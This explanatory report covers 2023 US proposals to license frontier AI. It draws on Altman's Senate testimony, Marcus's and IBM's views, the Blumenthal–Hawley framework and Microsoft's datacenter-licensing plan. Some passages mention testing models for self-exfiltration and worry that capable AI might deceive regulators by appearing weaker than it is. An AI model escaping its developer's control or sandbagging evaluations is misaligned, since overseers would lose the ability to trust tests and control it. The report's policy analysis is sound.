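# Industry support for licensing frontier AI in the United States in 2023

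## What a license for AI models would mean, and what happened from May to September 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked the United States government to license the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. An AI model is the trained program that runs a product such as the chatbot ChatGPT. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published the outline of a law under which an independent federal office, the "oversight body", would issue such licenses. At the time, a company needed no federal license to train or release a model of any size.

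A license here means a government permission that a company must hold before it may train or release a model, and that the government can refuse or take away. People used the word more loosely in 2023, grouping licensing with quite different powers such as registration. In *Questions for the Record*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), backed "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" together. The senators' text, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, likewise has companies "register" with the body that would license them.

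### Licenses and the weaker alternatives

Licensing in its strong form puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as it does for nuclear power and new drugs in the United States. A company cannot run a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. To get one, it must write a safety analysis and convince the commission that the plant will protect the public. The commission can refuse a license without proving that the plant is dangerous. Similarly, a drug manufacturer must run clinical trials and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may sell the drug only once the agency agrees that the evidence shows it to be safe and effective. The agency can withdraw its approval if worse evidence turns up later.

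Altman said licensing is common in fields such as power generation and drug manufacturing. Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who testified beside him in May, suggested the FDA as a model for regulating AI. Developers would have to prove that a program's benefits outweigh its harms, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary.

Suppose a company that needs no such license has finished training a model and wants to release it on Monday.

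Under a registration rule, a developer notifies the government and can then release its model without anyone's approval. It has to supply accurate facts about the model or the training run, but it doesn't have to prove anything about safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, included this type of requirement. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers of very large models and cloud companies that hosted very large clusters of chips had to report to the government. The government largely had to trust their reports because, according to the same paper, no existing regime has an independent technical means of checking the reported figures.

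Under a disclosure rule, the company can release the model on schedule, but it must publish what it knows about the model's training data, limits and accuracy so that customers and researchers can draw their own conclusions.

With voluntary testing, the company picks the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has passed. OpenAI already worked this way in 2023. In his written answers, Altman described an internal safety board that reviewed the most novel models, using numerical targets for some risks and broader judgment for others. OpenAI might well delay a model after such a review, but no government official could require it to.

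Liability, unlike licensing, applies only after a model has hurt someone, although fear of a large judgment may well make a company more careful before it releases anything. The injured person has to go to court and prove the injury, the model's role in causing it and, under the ordinary law of negligence, the company's carelessness. The senators wanted a private right of action, which is a right in statute for harmed individuals to sue a company directly, without waiting for an agency to act.

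A legislature can combine all of these, and the senators' outline combined several. But a "license" that an agency must give to everyone who files the right form is really registration. So the important questions about a 2023 licensing proposal are whether the agency could refuse a license and by what standard.

That standard is harder to write for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, which have been used for decades. Altman wrote in June 2023 that standardized tests for dangerous capabilities were still an active area of research. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favors approval rules for frontier AI, still called for significant groundwork before such rules could be effective.

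The power to refuse a license can also shut out newcomers as well as dangerous products, and the firms that help design it may bend it to their own advantage. This is usually called regulatory capture, which means that firms steer the regulator meant to control them, or its rules.

### Which models would need one

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the government to license only what people now call frontier models, the few most capable general-purpose models of their time. This excludes programs built for one job, such as reading X-rays. A model can drop out of the category without changing, as more capable models appear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a new model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) quotes that definition and adopts a similar one-year margin.

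The vocabulary was less settled in 2023. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) used the term "highly capable AI model". The senators referred to "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March.

A law needs a more precise test than "most capable", one that companies can check their models against. One option is a compute threshold, which covers every model whose training compute exceeds a set total. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second without a pause, would take almost four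 months to reach 10²⁶.

A capability threshold covers every model able to do certain dangerous things, regardless of how its developer trained it or how large the training run was. One example from the May hearing was the ability to help create new biological agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since written capability thresholds into their own safety policies.

The choice between compute and capability thresholds matters for licensing because a company must get a license before doing what it permits. A company knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists this as a strength of compute thresholds, along with fairly authoritative measurement methods and the possibility of verification by operators of computing sites. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A license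 to train therefore has to be based on compute or a forecast of capability, while a license to release can be based on tests.

Compute is a rough guide to danger all the same, and it errs in both directions. Training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is a 64-fold rise in three years, so a line that only one model crosses today may soon catch many unremarkable ones. Meanwhile better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes, identified four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under the line:

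- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- letting the finished model compute for longer when it answers.

The California report recommends using compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to pick out companies for closer scrutiny. Microsoft took a similar position in May 2023, proposing to begin with a compute threshold and replace it with a capability threshold "in short order".

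### The companies and the senators

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with backing from Elon Musk. It had become a business by the time ChatGPT made it famous in late 2022 (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and put its technology into products such as the Bing search engine. It had also built a supercomputer in Iowa exclusively for OpenAI, which used it to develop GPT-4. Microsoft endorsed Altman's call for licensing nine days after he made it, but because the two companies were such close partners, its support is weak evidence of what the rest of the industry wanted.

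Altman made that call before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which had eleven members in 2023. Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired it, and Hawley of Missouri was its ranking member (the minority party's leader on the subcommittee). Both had been attorneys general of their states. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described Hawley as a right-wing populist who had found an "unusual alignment" with the liberal Blumenthal, and reported in early June that Hawley was already circulating his own outline for AI legislation.

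### What a hearing, a framework and a bill can do

Congressional committees hold hearings to gather information, and a hearing does not itself change the law. *Types of Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a committee may hold one before any bill exists, and that it does not have to draft legislation afterwards or follow the testimony if it does. The subcommittee swears in its witnesses, so a witness who knowingly lies about a fact risks prosecution. But the oath does not bind witnesses to their opinions about what Congress should do, so Altman could have stopped supporting licensing the next day without breaking it.

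After a hearing, senators may send witnesses further questions, known as questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing for publication. Neither these answers nor spoken testimony commits a company to a policy, but the written answers are somewhat better evidence of what the company thinks because it has had time to choose its words.

A framework sets out what senators would like a later bill to contain, and has no formal standing in the Senate. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the official record of the September hearing, Blumenthal described the framework he wrote with Hawley as "basically a blueprint" and said they had circulated it to encourage comment. His office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) presented it as principles for "upcoming legislative efforts". Its title, "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", is a little misleading,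 because there was no such act and the two senators had not yet turned the framework into a bill. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year.

A bill is legislation that a member has formally introduced, with a number and a text that other members can amend and vote on. According to Ben's Guide, the Government Publishing Office's introduction to lawmaking, a bill becomes an act once both houses have passed it and the president has approved it, or once Congress has overridden a veto. It binds no one until then. Even after an AI licensing bill became an act, the new office would still have had to hire staff and write the detailed rules on what an applicant must show.

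### The events in order

- **May 16, 2023:** Altman testifies before the subcommittee and proposes an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems.
- **May 25:** Microsoft publishes *Governing AI*, which endorses Altman's proposal and adds a datacenter license, a permission for operators of the computing sites where such models are built or run.
- **June 22:** Altman answers the senators' written questions and supports licensing again.
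- **September 8:** Blumenthal and Hawley announce their framework, with a licensing regime as its first item.
- **September 12:** Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, tells the subcommittee that advanced models should require licenses.

The subcommittee held another hearing on July 25, between those in May and September. The three titles suggest that its leaders hoped to move toward legislation: "Rules for Artificial Intelligence" in May, "Principles for Regulation" in July, and "Legislating on Artificial Intelligence" in September.

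These events raise two questions. The first is how fully anyone had worked out the licensing schemes being endorsed, including which models would need a license, what an applicant would have to prove, and on what grounds an official could refuse. The second is which political conditions allowed OpenAI, its investor and two senators from opposing parties to ask for much the same thing within four months.

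The most direct evidence about the design of a license is the sworn testimony, the written answers, the company papers and the senators' text. Comparing these with fully drafted rules makes a missing definition or standard easy to spot. But supporting licensing committed the companies to little while no bill existed, so their conduct after legislators proposed real obligations is a better test of how serious they were. The evidence about political conditions is less direct, and consists of opinion polls, lobbying records and earlier cases of companies that asked for regulation. It can show that the public was worried or that a company was lobbying, but seldom why a particular executive or senator decided to back licensing.

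## The hearing of May 16, 2023 and the written answers that followed

Three witnesses testified for almost three hours on May 16, 2023: Altman, Gary Marcus, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Altman's long written statement included a few sentences about licensing. During the hearing he also endorsed a new agency, tests that models must pass, outside auditors, and a power to revoke licenses. Marcus and Senator Lindsey Graham had suggested an agency before Altman called for one, and revoking licenses was Graham's idea. The testimony is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's chief executive would agree to in public, but not all of it is evidence of what the company had worked out beforehand.

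The official record, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published in 2024, is safer to quote than the press transcripts. Tech Policy Press, for example, printed Altman's offer to recommend people to run the new agency as if Senator John Kennedy had made it. The same transcript has Montgomery discussing a British ban on certain uses of AI, but she was talking about the European Union.

### The proposal before the questions

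Most of Altman's written testimony describes OpenAI's structure, products and safety work, and licensing comes up near the end. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". (OpenAI's website dates this text June 22, the day of his later written answers, but he prepared it for the May hearing.)

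This sentence alone does not make clear whether OpenAI wanted officials to be able to stop a release, because the "or" allows for a registration rule, which requires nobody's permission.

Altman wanted companies to test their most powerful models before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to publish the results. Because the technology changes quickly, he suggested that the government bring together experts and organizations to write safety standards and update them regularly. He also asked policymakers to consider how licensing could work globally. He proposed no standards of his own and did not name an American office that would issue the licenses.

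When Altman summarized the proposal aloud, he said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements", omitting registration and changing "should" to "might". Such edits in a short opening statement are weak evidence of a change in position. Both versions used a capability threshold and covered development as well as release. A license to develop a model needs a trigger other than capability, such as training compute, and Altman named one only when a senator asked him to define the law's scope.

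### An agency, tests and auditors

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power. He said nobody can just decide to build a nuclear plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses plants and controls how companies build them. He asked Altman whether OpenAI's tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and added, "We've been calling for this." Graham then asked about a dedicated agency, and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic about that". When Graham suggested that the agency should be able to put a company out of business by taking away its license, Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

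Graham supplied the content through leading questions, and Altman agreed to it. The exchange is therefore good evidence that Altman was willing to publicly support a strong form of licensing, but not that OpenAI had a design in mind.

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. He then asked each witness to name two or three rules they would impose if they were king or queen for a day. He interrupted Montgomery several times to ask which rules she meant, and told Marcus, "please don't just use concepts."

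Altman gave him three proposals:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could withdraw the license, and it would make sure that companies complied with safety standards.
- The standards would center on dangerous capabilities, and a model would have to pass specific tests before its developer could deploy it. One test would check whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning that it can copy itself and escape from the computers its developer controls.
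- Independent experts would audit the model and say whether it met the stated safety thresholds, including "percentages of performance on question X or Y".

This was Altman's clearest description of a license in the strong sense. An official could refuse permission because a model had failed a test, and someone other than the developer would check the result. The self-replication example had a precedent. According to Altman's written testimony, before OpenAI released GPT-4, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had made a preliminary evaluation of the model's ability to carry out certain autonomous actions.

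Altman used X and Y as placeholders. He did not say what result on a self-replication test would disqualify a model, who would set the pass mark, or whether a developer could modify a failed model and try again. He told Kennedy that OpenAI could give his office "a long other list" of important things to test, and agreed to send it when Kennedy asked.

Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a commentary written that week, argued that there had been "little work done to flesh out" such a system. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told the publication that she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal. The article also raised a more basic problem with the tests. People who worry about extremely capable AI expect it to be good at deceiving humans, so it might trick regulators by appearing weaker and more harmless than it is. Independent auditors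 would not solve this by themselves, because they could be fooled in the same way. The article did acknowledge that the worst-case risks were a hard problem and that, unsurprisingly, Altman had not settled every detail.

Kennedy also asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said he loved his current job but that OpenAI would be happy to recommend other people. The tone was light and Kennedy had invited the offer, but OpenAI was offering to suggest who should grant licenses that it would likely apply for.

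### Which models Altman had in mind

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pointed out that any law would need a section defining what it regulated, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it".

Altman said the easiest way to decide which models needed a license would be a compute threshold. Congress would have to let the threshold change, and it might need to come down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he considered harder to write but more accurate. A model that could do "X, Y, and Z" would need a license, and he left it to the senators to choose which capabilities those would be. Smaller companies, open-source developers and individual researchers working below the threshold would have a different framework, which might include some rules of its own.

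Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities he would propose. Altman said he would rather follow up with the senator's office than answer off the cuff, but Ossoff urged him to give an opinion anyway, since this was not lawmaking. Altman then gave as examples a model that could "help create novel biological agents" and one that could "persuade, manipulate, influence a person's behavior or a person's beliefs".

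The biological example is a reasonable start because it points to a recognizable danger that most existing software does not pose. A statute would still need to define how much help is too much, since a textbook or a search engine can also help a biologist.

The persuasion example is much harder to use. Earlier that morning, when Hawley asked about elections, Altman had named the ability of "these models to manipulate, to persuade" as one of his greatest concerns. Marcus had told Hawley about a paper, then unpublished, on opinionated language models that changed their users' views. Read literally, Altman's threshold would therefore have covered models already on the market. It might also have faced a First Amendment challenge. According to Understanding AI, Kaminski thought courts would probably strike down a law requiring a license to generate political speech with AI, as a prior restraint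 (a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken). A license for persuasive models would apply to the model and not to particular speech, but opponents could make a similar argument against it.

Altman had also just told Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". Hirono had said that she could not imagine a licensing scheme able to regulate something so vast, and had asked whether the witnesses were thinking of a system like the Federal Trade Commission's or the Federal Communications Commission's. Altman first proposed labeling AI-generated images. Hirono answered that this did not require "an entire licensing scheme", and he agreed. He wanted licensing for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and he said that "may take a long time".

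He probably meant that a model should need a license once it became far more persuasive than GPT-4. But he did not say how much more persuasive, and lawmakers would have to specify that in a statute.

The answer to Hirono also meant that the proposal would place little burden on OpenAI in the short run. If licensing started somewhere above GPT-4, the company could keep selling all its current products without seeking permission. Altman told Hawley later in the hearing that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months, so licensing would not delay any scheduled successor either. None of this shows that he was insincere, because someone who believes that the serious danger lies in future models would also want to license those and leave today's alone.

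### Permission to train or permission to release

The nuclear comparison came up again near the end of the hearing, when Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, said that nobody should build an AI system without a license, just as nobody builds a nuclear reactor without one, and that licensing should involve independent testing. "I think it's a great analogy," Altman said.

The comparison, as Graham and Welch used it, puts the license before construction, which for an AI model would be before training. Altman was less consistent about timing. His opening statement covered development and release, while the tests he described to Kennedy would come after training and before deployment. When Hawley then asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems beyond GPT-4, Altman disagreed with a pause and said that what mattered was audits and "safety standards that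 a model needs to pass before training". Since an untrained model cannot be tested, he may have meant that a developer should first test its previous model, or show that it had taken precautions, but no senator asked him to clarify.

If a company needs a license only to release a model, it can spend heavily on training before an official examines the result. If the model is dangerous, someone could steal it before that review. The capability threshold that Altman preferred suits a license to release, while the compute threshold he called easiest could also work for a license to train.

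Altman was clearer about what should happen once a model was in use. Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid deploying software capable of something harmful, or only the harmful act itself. Altman said it should forbid both, calling himself "a believer in defense in depth".

The analogy was also broader than the proposal, because Welch spoke of licensing "an AI system" without limiting it to frontier models. A minute or two earlier, Altman had told him that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that smaller startups and open-source projects needed room to work.

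### Objections from the other witnesses and the subcommittee's leaders

#### IBM's case for regulating uses

Montgomery thought the license would regulate the wrong thing. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), she wrote that regulating the technology apart from its uses would be "a serious error". She compared AI to a wrench, which someone can use to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for desks and airplanes depend mainly on what the product is for. Under IBM's approach, which it called "precision regulation", a chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, and a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face strict ones, including an impact assessment and bias tests.

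Under IBM's approach, OpenAI could release a frontier model without permission, and strict rules would apply when, for example, a bank used it to judge loan applications. The approach addresses harms that regulators already understand, in industries they already supervise. Hirono objected that people can ask the same tool for a joke or for material that helps them commit election fraud, so a rule based on use has trouble separating the two. The approach also does little about the biological danger that Altman named, because a person who wants help making a pathogen would not fill in an impact assessment as a bank or an employer would.

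Montgomery made some concessions under questioning. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said, "I don't think so." Asked whether the tools should need a license, she said, "some of them, potentially, yes". When Senator Cory Booker asked if she could imagine a need for a specialized, nimble agency, she answered, "Oh, absolutely." Her written answers of June 5, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), were firmer. She recommended enforcement by existing agencies with technical expertise, ways to find gaps in their powers, and federal rules that would override similar state laws. She did not ask for a new agency or for licenses.

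Montgomery reversed her position on lawsuits. At the hearing, Blumenthal suggested that the duty of care IBM favored would fit a private right of action, and Montgomery said, "Yes, that's exactly right." Less than three weeks later, she wrote that agencies should enforce the rules "rather than through a private right of action". She may have said yes at the hearing simply to be agreeable, or before she had time to consult IBM's lawyers. Altman's quick replies to Graham should be read with the same caution.

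#### Marcus on safety reviews and capture

Marcus supported licensing, and in one respect he wanted more of it than Altman did. He proposed that an agency conduct a safety review, like the FDA's, before a company offered a system to roughly 100 million people. Because the requirement depended on the number of users rather than on compute or capability, it could have covered chatbots no more capable than those of 2023. The agency would also monitor systems after release and recall them if necessary.

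In his written answers of June 13, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) explained how a review might proceed. He wrote that a company planning a large release should submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small releases for research would need only "simple registration". He suggested the FDA's organization chart as a starting point, with a commissioner at the top and directors for different kinds of AI or different risks.

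That is more of a procedure than Altman ever offered. It covers what the applicant files, who reads it and what the reviewers can ask for. It still lacks a rule for how safe is safe enough, beyond Marcus's statement at the hearing that benefits should outweigh harms. Counting users would also miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally, or an unpopular one that a few criminals misused.

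In his written answers, Marcus also used "licensing" for something weaker. He paired it with watermarking and said the purpose of both was to trace liability for harm. A license for that purpose is more like a car's number plate, and a registration rule could achieve the same thing.

Welch asked the witnesses what dangers a new agency might bring. Altman worried that it might slow American companies so much that China or another country would move ahead, and that it might impose costs OpenAI could bear but smaller companies could not. Marcus agreed and added the danger of regulatory capture. He said the government might appear to act but achieve little, except that "we just keep out the little players".

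Altman's threshold addresses part of this concern, because a startup with a modest model would not need a license, but one building a frontier model to compete with OpenAI still would. When Booker raised the concentration of power in the industry, Altman said that only a small number of companies would be able to train such models anyway, because of the resources required. He saw both benefits and dangers in that, and said one benefit was that the government would have fewer companies to watch. His answer is consistent with sincere concern about safety and with being content to have few rivals.

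#### Doubts from Blumenthal and Hawley

The subcommittee's two leaders showed little enthusiasm for licensing in May, though they would put it first in their September framework. Blumenthal's opening statement called for testing, disclosure of known risks, access for independent researchers, limits or bans on some uses, and liability for harm, but did not mention licenses.

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal gave a warning based on a career spent largely in law enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but unless it gave them money and scientific expertise, the companies "will run circles around them". Solving the problem would take more than "the words or the concepts, licensing, new agency". This objection applies especially to Altman's version of licensing, because an office that refuses licenses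 on the basis of dangerous-capability tests needs staff who understand those tests as well as the applicants do. In 2023, many of the people with that knowledge worked for the companies that would be applying.

Hawley distrusted the agency, saying that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested that Congress instead create a broad federal private right of action, open to class actions, for people harmed by generative AI, and asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could not already sue OpenAI. Marcus said that lawsuits could take a decade or more and that existing law did not clearly cover some harms, such as misinformation produced in bulk by a foreign government. Hawley replied that the threat of being sued was powerful enough to change a company's behavior.

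Senator Josh Hawley's press release that day, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), promoted his proposal for lawsuits and did not mention licensing.

Graham and Welch, who spoke most strongly for licensing, attended as members of the full Judiciary Committee and did not belong to the subcommittee. The hearing is therefore good evidence that a Republican and a Democrat were ready to support licenses in principle, at a time when many senators regretted their slow response to social media. Nothing in the hearing suggests that Blumenthal and Hawley already had a licensing scheme in mind.

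### What Altman delivered on June 22

After the hearing, according to Understanding AI, Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs" and praised his willingness to "commit to specific action". Altman sent his answers to questions for the record on June 22.

Kennedy followed up on the promised list by asking which dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used. He separately asked for "a specific list of tests that a model has to pass" before deployment.

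Altman gave Kennedy a substantive answer about the evaluations. He enclosed the GPT-4 System Card, a report OpenAI had published when it released the model, and gave page numbers. The report lists the dangers OpenAI looked for and describes how the company investigated them, what it found and how it responded.

Altman described OpenAI's internal reviews instead of giving Kennedy the list of tests that a model must pass. His example of a numerical target was refusing "a certain percentage of outputs" in some category of risk, but he gave no percentage. In his May testimony he had said that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of the time to produce content that OpenAI disallows, but he did not say what lower figure would have stopped the release. For other risks, OpenAI considered whether its understanding had "converged" to a stable point that it believed was sufficiently safe. A company can use that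 to guide its own decisions, but a licensing office could hardly apply it, because it depends on how confident the applicant feels.

The published record contains no follow-up from Altman to Ossoff. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists written questions to Altman from Senators Durbin, Blumenthal, Kennedy and Tillis, but none from Ossoff. Altman's answers to them do not define any capability that should trigger a license. He told Kennedy and Durbin that "precisely how to define such models" was still an open question, as was how to avoid burdening smaller firms. Altman had offered Ossoff a follow-up, but Ossoff chose to hear two examples on the spot, so it would be unfair to say Altman broke a promise. He may also have written to Ossoff privately.

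He did suggest a new threshold, under which licensing would apply to future models likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". This threshold would move with the technology, whereas a fixed number would soon go out of date. But someone would have to decide that the earlier models were safe, and if OpenAI's own review counted, the company would be helping to set the baseline for its own license.

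The proposal changed over five weeks as follows.

| | Written testimony for May 16 | Altman's answers at the hearing | Written answers of June 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who issues licenses** | Not stated | A new agency | Not stated |
| **Models covered** | Those above a capability threshold | Those above a capability threshold, or a compute threshold as the easier option | Future models likely to exceed those already shown to be safe |
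| **What a developer must do** | Test before release and publish the results | Pass specific tests before deployment | Possibly assess risks before deployment and adopt strong safeguards |
| **Outside checks** | External testing and validation | Independent audits | Not stated as a license condition |
| **Withdrawal of a license** | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

Altman's written answers in June were weaker than what he told Kennedy in person. He wrote that licensees "could be required to perform pre-deployment risk assessments", but a company can perform an assessment without passing it. He sent Kennedy and Durbin identical paragraphs about licensing, so OpenAI had probably settled on the wording with some care.

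OpenAI had not necessarily retreated, since Altman again supported licensing and pointed out that air travel, banking and other fields already use it. Neither Durbin nor Kennedy had asked him specifically about an agency or about revoking licenses. But Durbin had asked which regulations he supported, and Kennedy had asked what Congress should consider when writing a law. Those questions gave OpenAI an obvious opportunity to describe a fuller design, if it had one and wanted to publish it.

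Altman's written answers were more concrete about liability than about licensing, for which they gave no criteria for refusing a license. Durbin asked what features mattered most in a legal framework for harm caused by AI, and Altman wrote that developers, companies building on their models, and users should each be responsible for the choices they control. He suggested facts that could decide who was responsible, such as whether the developer had stated which uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had deliberately got around them. These criteria would favor developers that, like OpenAI, already published usage policies and safeguards, but a court could apply them.

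### How far the testimony can be trusted

Altman testified under oath, which gives more weight to his factual statements than to his proposals. He said, for example, that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before its release and was not yet training GPT-5. Marcus, sitting beside him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". But a person can sincerely fear a technology without having decided how to regulate it, and can later change his mind. When Altman next testified to Congress, in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

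Testimony also reveals little about work that a company keeps private. Blumenthal mentioned that he had talked with Altman privately, and OpenAI may have shown senators or their staff more detail than it published. Each senator had seven minutes in the first round of the hearing, so it would be unreasonable to expect Altman to explain there how a company could appeal against the refusal of a license. The omissions from his written answers are more significant, because he had five weeks to prepare and could answer at any length. He still did not specify which models would need a license or what tests they would have to pass.

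## Company policy papers: Microsoft's licensing plan and the positions of other developers

A company has time to choose its words in a policy paper, as Altman did in his written answers. If a paper lacks a definition or a standard, the company had probably not settled the point or did not want to publish its answer. The 2023 papers are therefore good evidence of what each developer was willing to ask for in public and how much detail it could offer. They are weaker evidence of commitment, because they are not written under oath, a company can abandon one without explanation, and its lobbyists may tell congressional staff something different in private.

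Microsoft published the fullest plan for licensing, *Governing AI*, on May 25, 2023. OpenAI also supported licensing in its papers, but in less detail. Anthropic and Google proposed other kinds of regulation, and IBM opposed licensing.

### The layers of Microsoft's plan

Microsoft organized its plan around the "tech stack", the layers of software and hardware that an AI product needs. Take a bank that uses GPT-4 to help assess mortgage applications. The bank's own program is the top layer. It sends questions to GPT-4, the middle layer, and GPT-4 runs on chips in a Microsoft datacenter, the bottom layer. (Microsoft's diagram has five layers, but the company wanted the law to concentrate on these three.)

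Under Microsoft's plan, a bank that used AI to help decide who gets a mortgage would not need a license. The law already forbids banks to discriminate by race or gender in mortgage lending, and Microsoft wanted it to apply in the same way when AI is involved. Regulators would keep enforcing existing rules but would have to hire people who understand AI. The FDA, for instance, would need experts to judge how drug companies use AI in clinical trials.

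Microsoft proposed requiring developers of "highly capable" models, its term for frontier models, to get a license from a new agency. Operators of the datacenters used for these models would need a separate license.

Microsoft's proposal for the top layer was close to what IBM's Christina Montgomery had told the Senate nine days earlier. Montgomery wanted to regulate only the uses of AI. Microsoft went further because it thought the most powerful models were hard to predict. Larger models had shown some abilities that nobody had foreseen and that smaller models lacked. Microsoft wrote that even after rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. Rules on particular uses, such as mortgage lending, do not address abilities that nobody knows about yet or users who set out to turn a model into a weapon.

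### What a developer would have to do

After endorsing Altman's call for licensing, Microsoft described what a license might require. A developer would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
- assess the model's risks, looking especially for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities;
- have experts inside and outside the company test the model extensively before release;
- pass through several checkpoints along the way;
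- monitor the model after release, to make sure that its safeguards work and that people remain in control of it.

Microsoft's plan is clearer about timing than Altman's testimony. Microsoft wanted a license to cover both development and deployment, and the regulator would be told about a model before its training began.

Microsoft did not say whether an official could stop a training run at a checkpoint or whether the developer would only have to review its own work and file a report. The power to stop a run would be formidable, because the developer might already have spent tens of millions of dollars by then, while a self-review would add little to registration.

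Under Microsoft's plan, controls on a model's release would depend on how risky the model appeared and how well its users, the regulator and others could manage the remaining risks. Microsoft's diagram also mentions licensing deployment for "permitted uses", though the company did not elaborate on the idea. A regulator might, for example, let vetted laboratories use a model for drug research while keeping it out of a public chatbot. This would give officials an option between full approval and refusal, much as the FDA approves a drug for particular conditions.

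Besides safety, Microsoft wanted licensing to keep developers and the regulator regularly sharing information, and to provide a basis for cooperation with other countries. It pointed out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can easily move them across a border. An American license would do little about a copy running abroad unless the other country had similar rules.

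### Which models Microsoft meant

Microsoft wanted to start with a compute threshold and soon move to a capability threshold, but it proposed no compute figure.

Microsoft suggested two tests for the later capability threshold. The first was high ability in areas that matter for safety and security, which resembles Altman's biological example. The second was a new breakthrough that people needed to understand better before going further. This second test would cover a model because it was surprising, even if nobody had shown it to be dangerous. It fits Microsoft's worry about unpredictability, but a legislature would find it very hard to write into law because nobody can list surprises in advance.

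Microsoft also left unclear whether GPT-4 would have needed a license. It wrote that it did not aim to regulate "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today", only a small number of very advanced models. Yet it used GPT-4 to illustrate what highly capable models can do, and it referred to "today's highly capable AI models" when describing its datacenters. A compute threshold would have settled the question, and Microsoft was in a better position than almost anyone to suggest one because it had built the machine on which OpenAI developed GPT-4.

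### Licensing the datacenters

A developer would struggle to evade a licensing law by training a model in secret, because training takes an enormous number of chips. The system Microsoft built for OpenAI in Iowa contained more than 10,000 advanced graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. It ranked among the world's five most powerful supercomputers when it opened in 2020. A government can track a few dozen such sites much more easily than it can watch every group of programmers. Microsoft therefore called datacenters "an effective control point" and wanted their operators to help enforce the model license.

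To get a datacenter license, an operator would have to meet technical standards in cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly show that it complied with export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Microsoft compared this to the regulation of telecommunications networks. Once licensed, the operator would have to protect the models on its machines from attackers and share information about threats with the developer and the regulator. It could also help enforce export rules as they changed.

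If a company without a model license rented 10,000 chips for four months, under Microsoft's plan the datacenter operator would check who the customer was, recognize that the job was large enough to train a frontier model, and report it. The regulator would then find out that the company had no license. This is the most practical part of the proposal because it explains how an official would learn about a violation. But Microsoft described the reporting rule only as "one possible approach".

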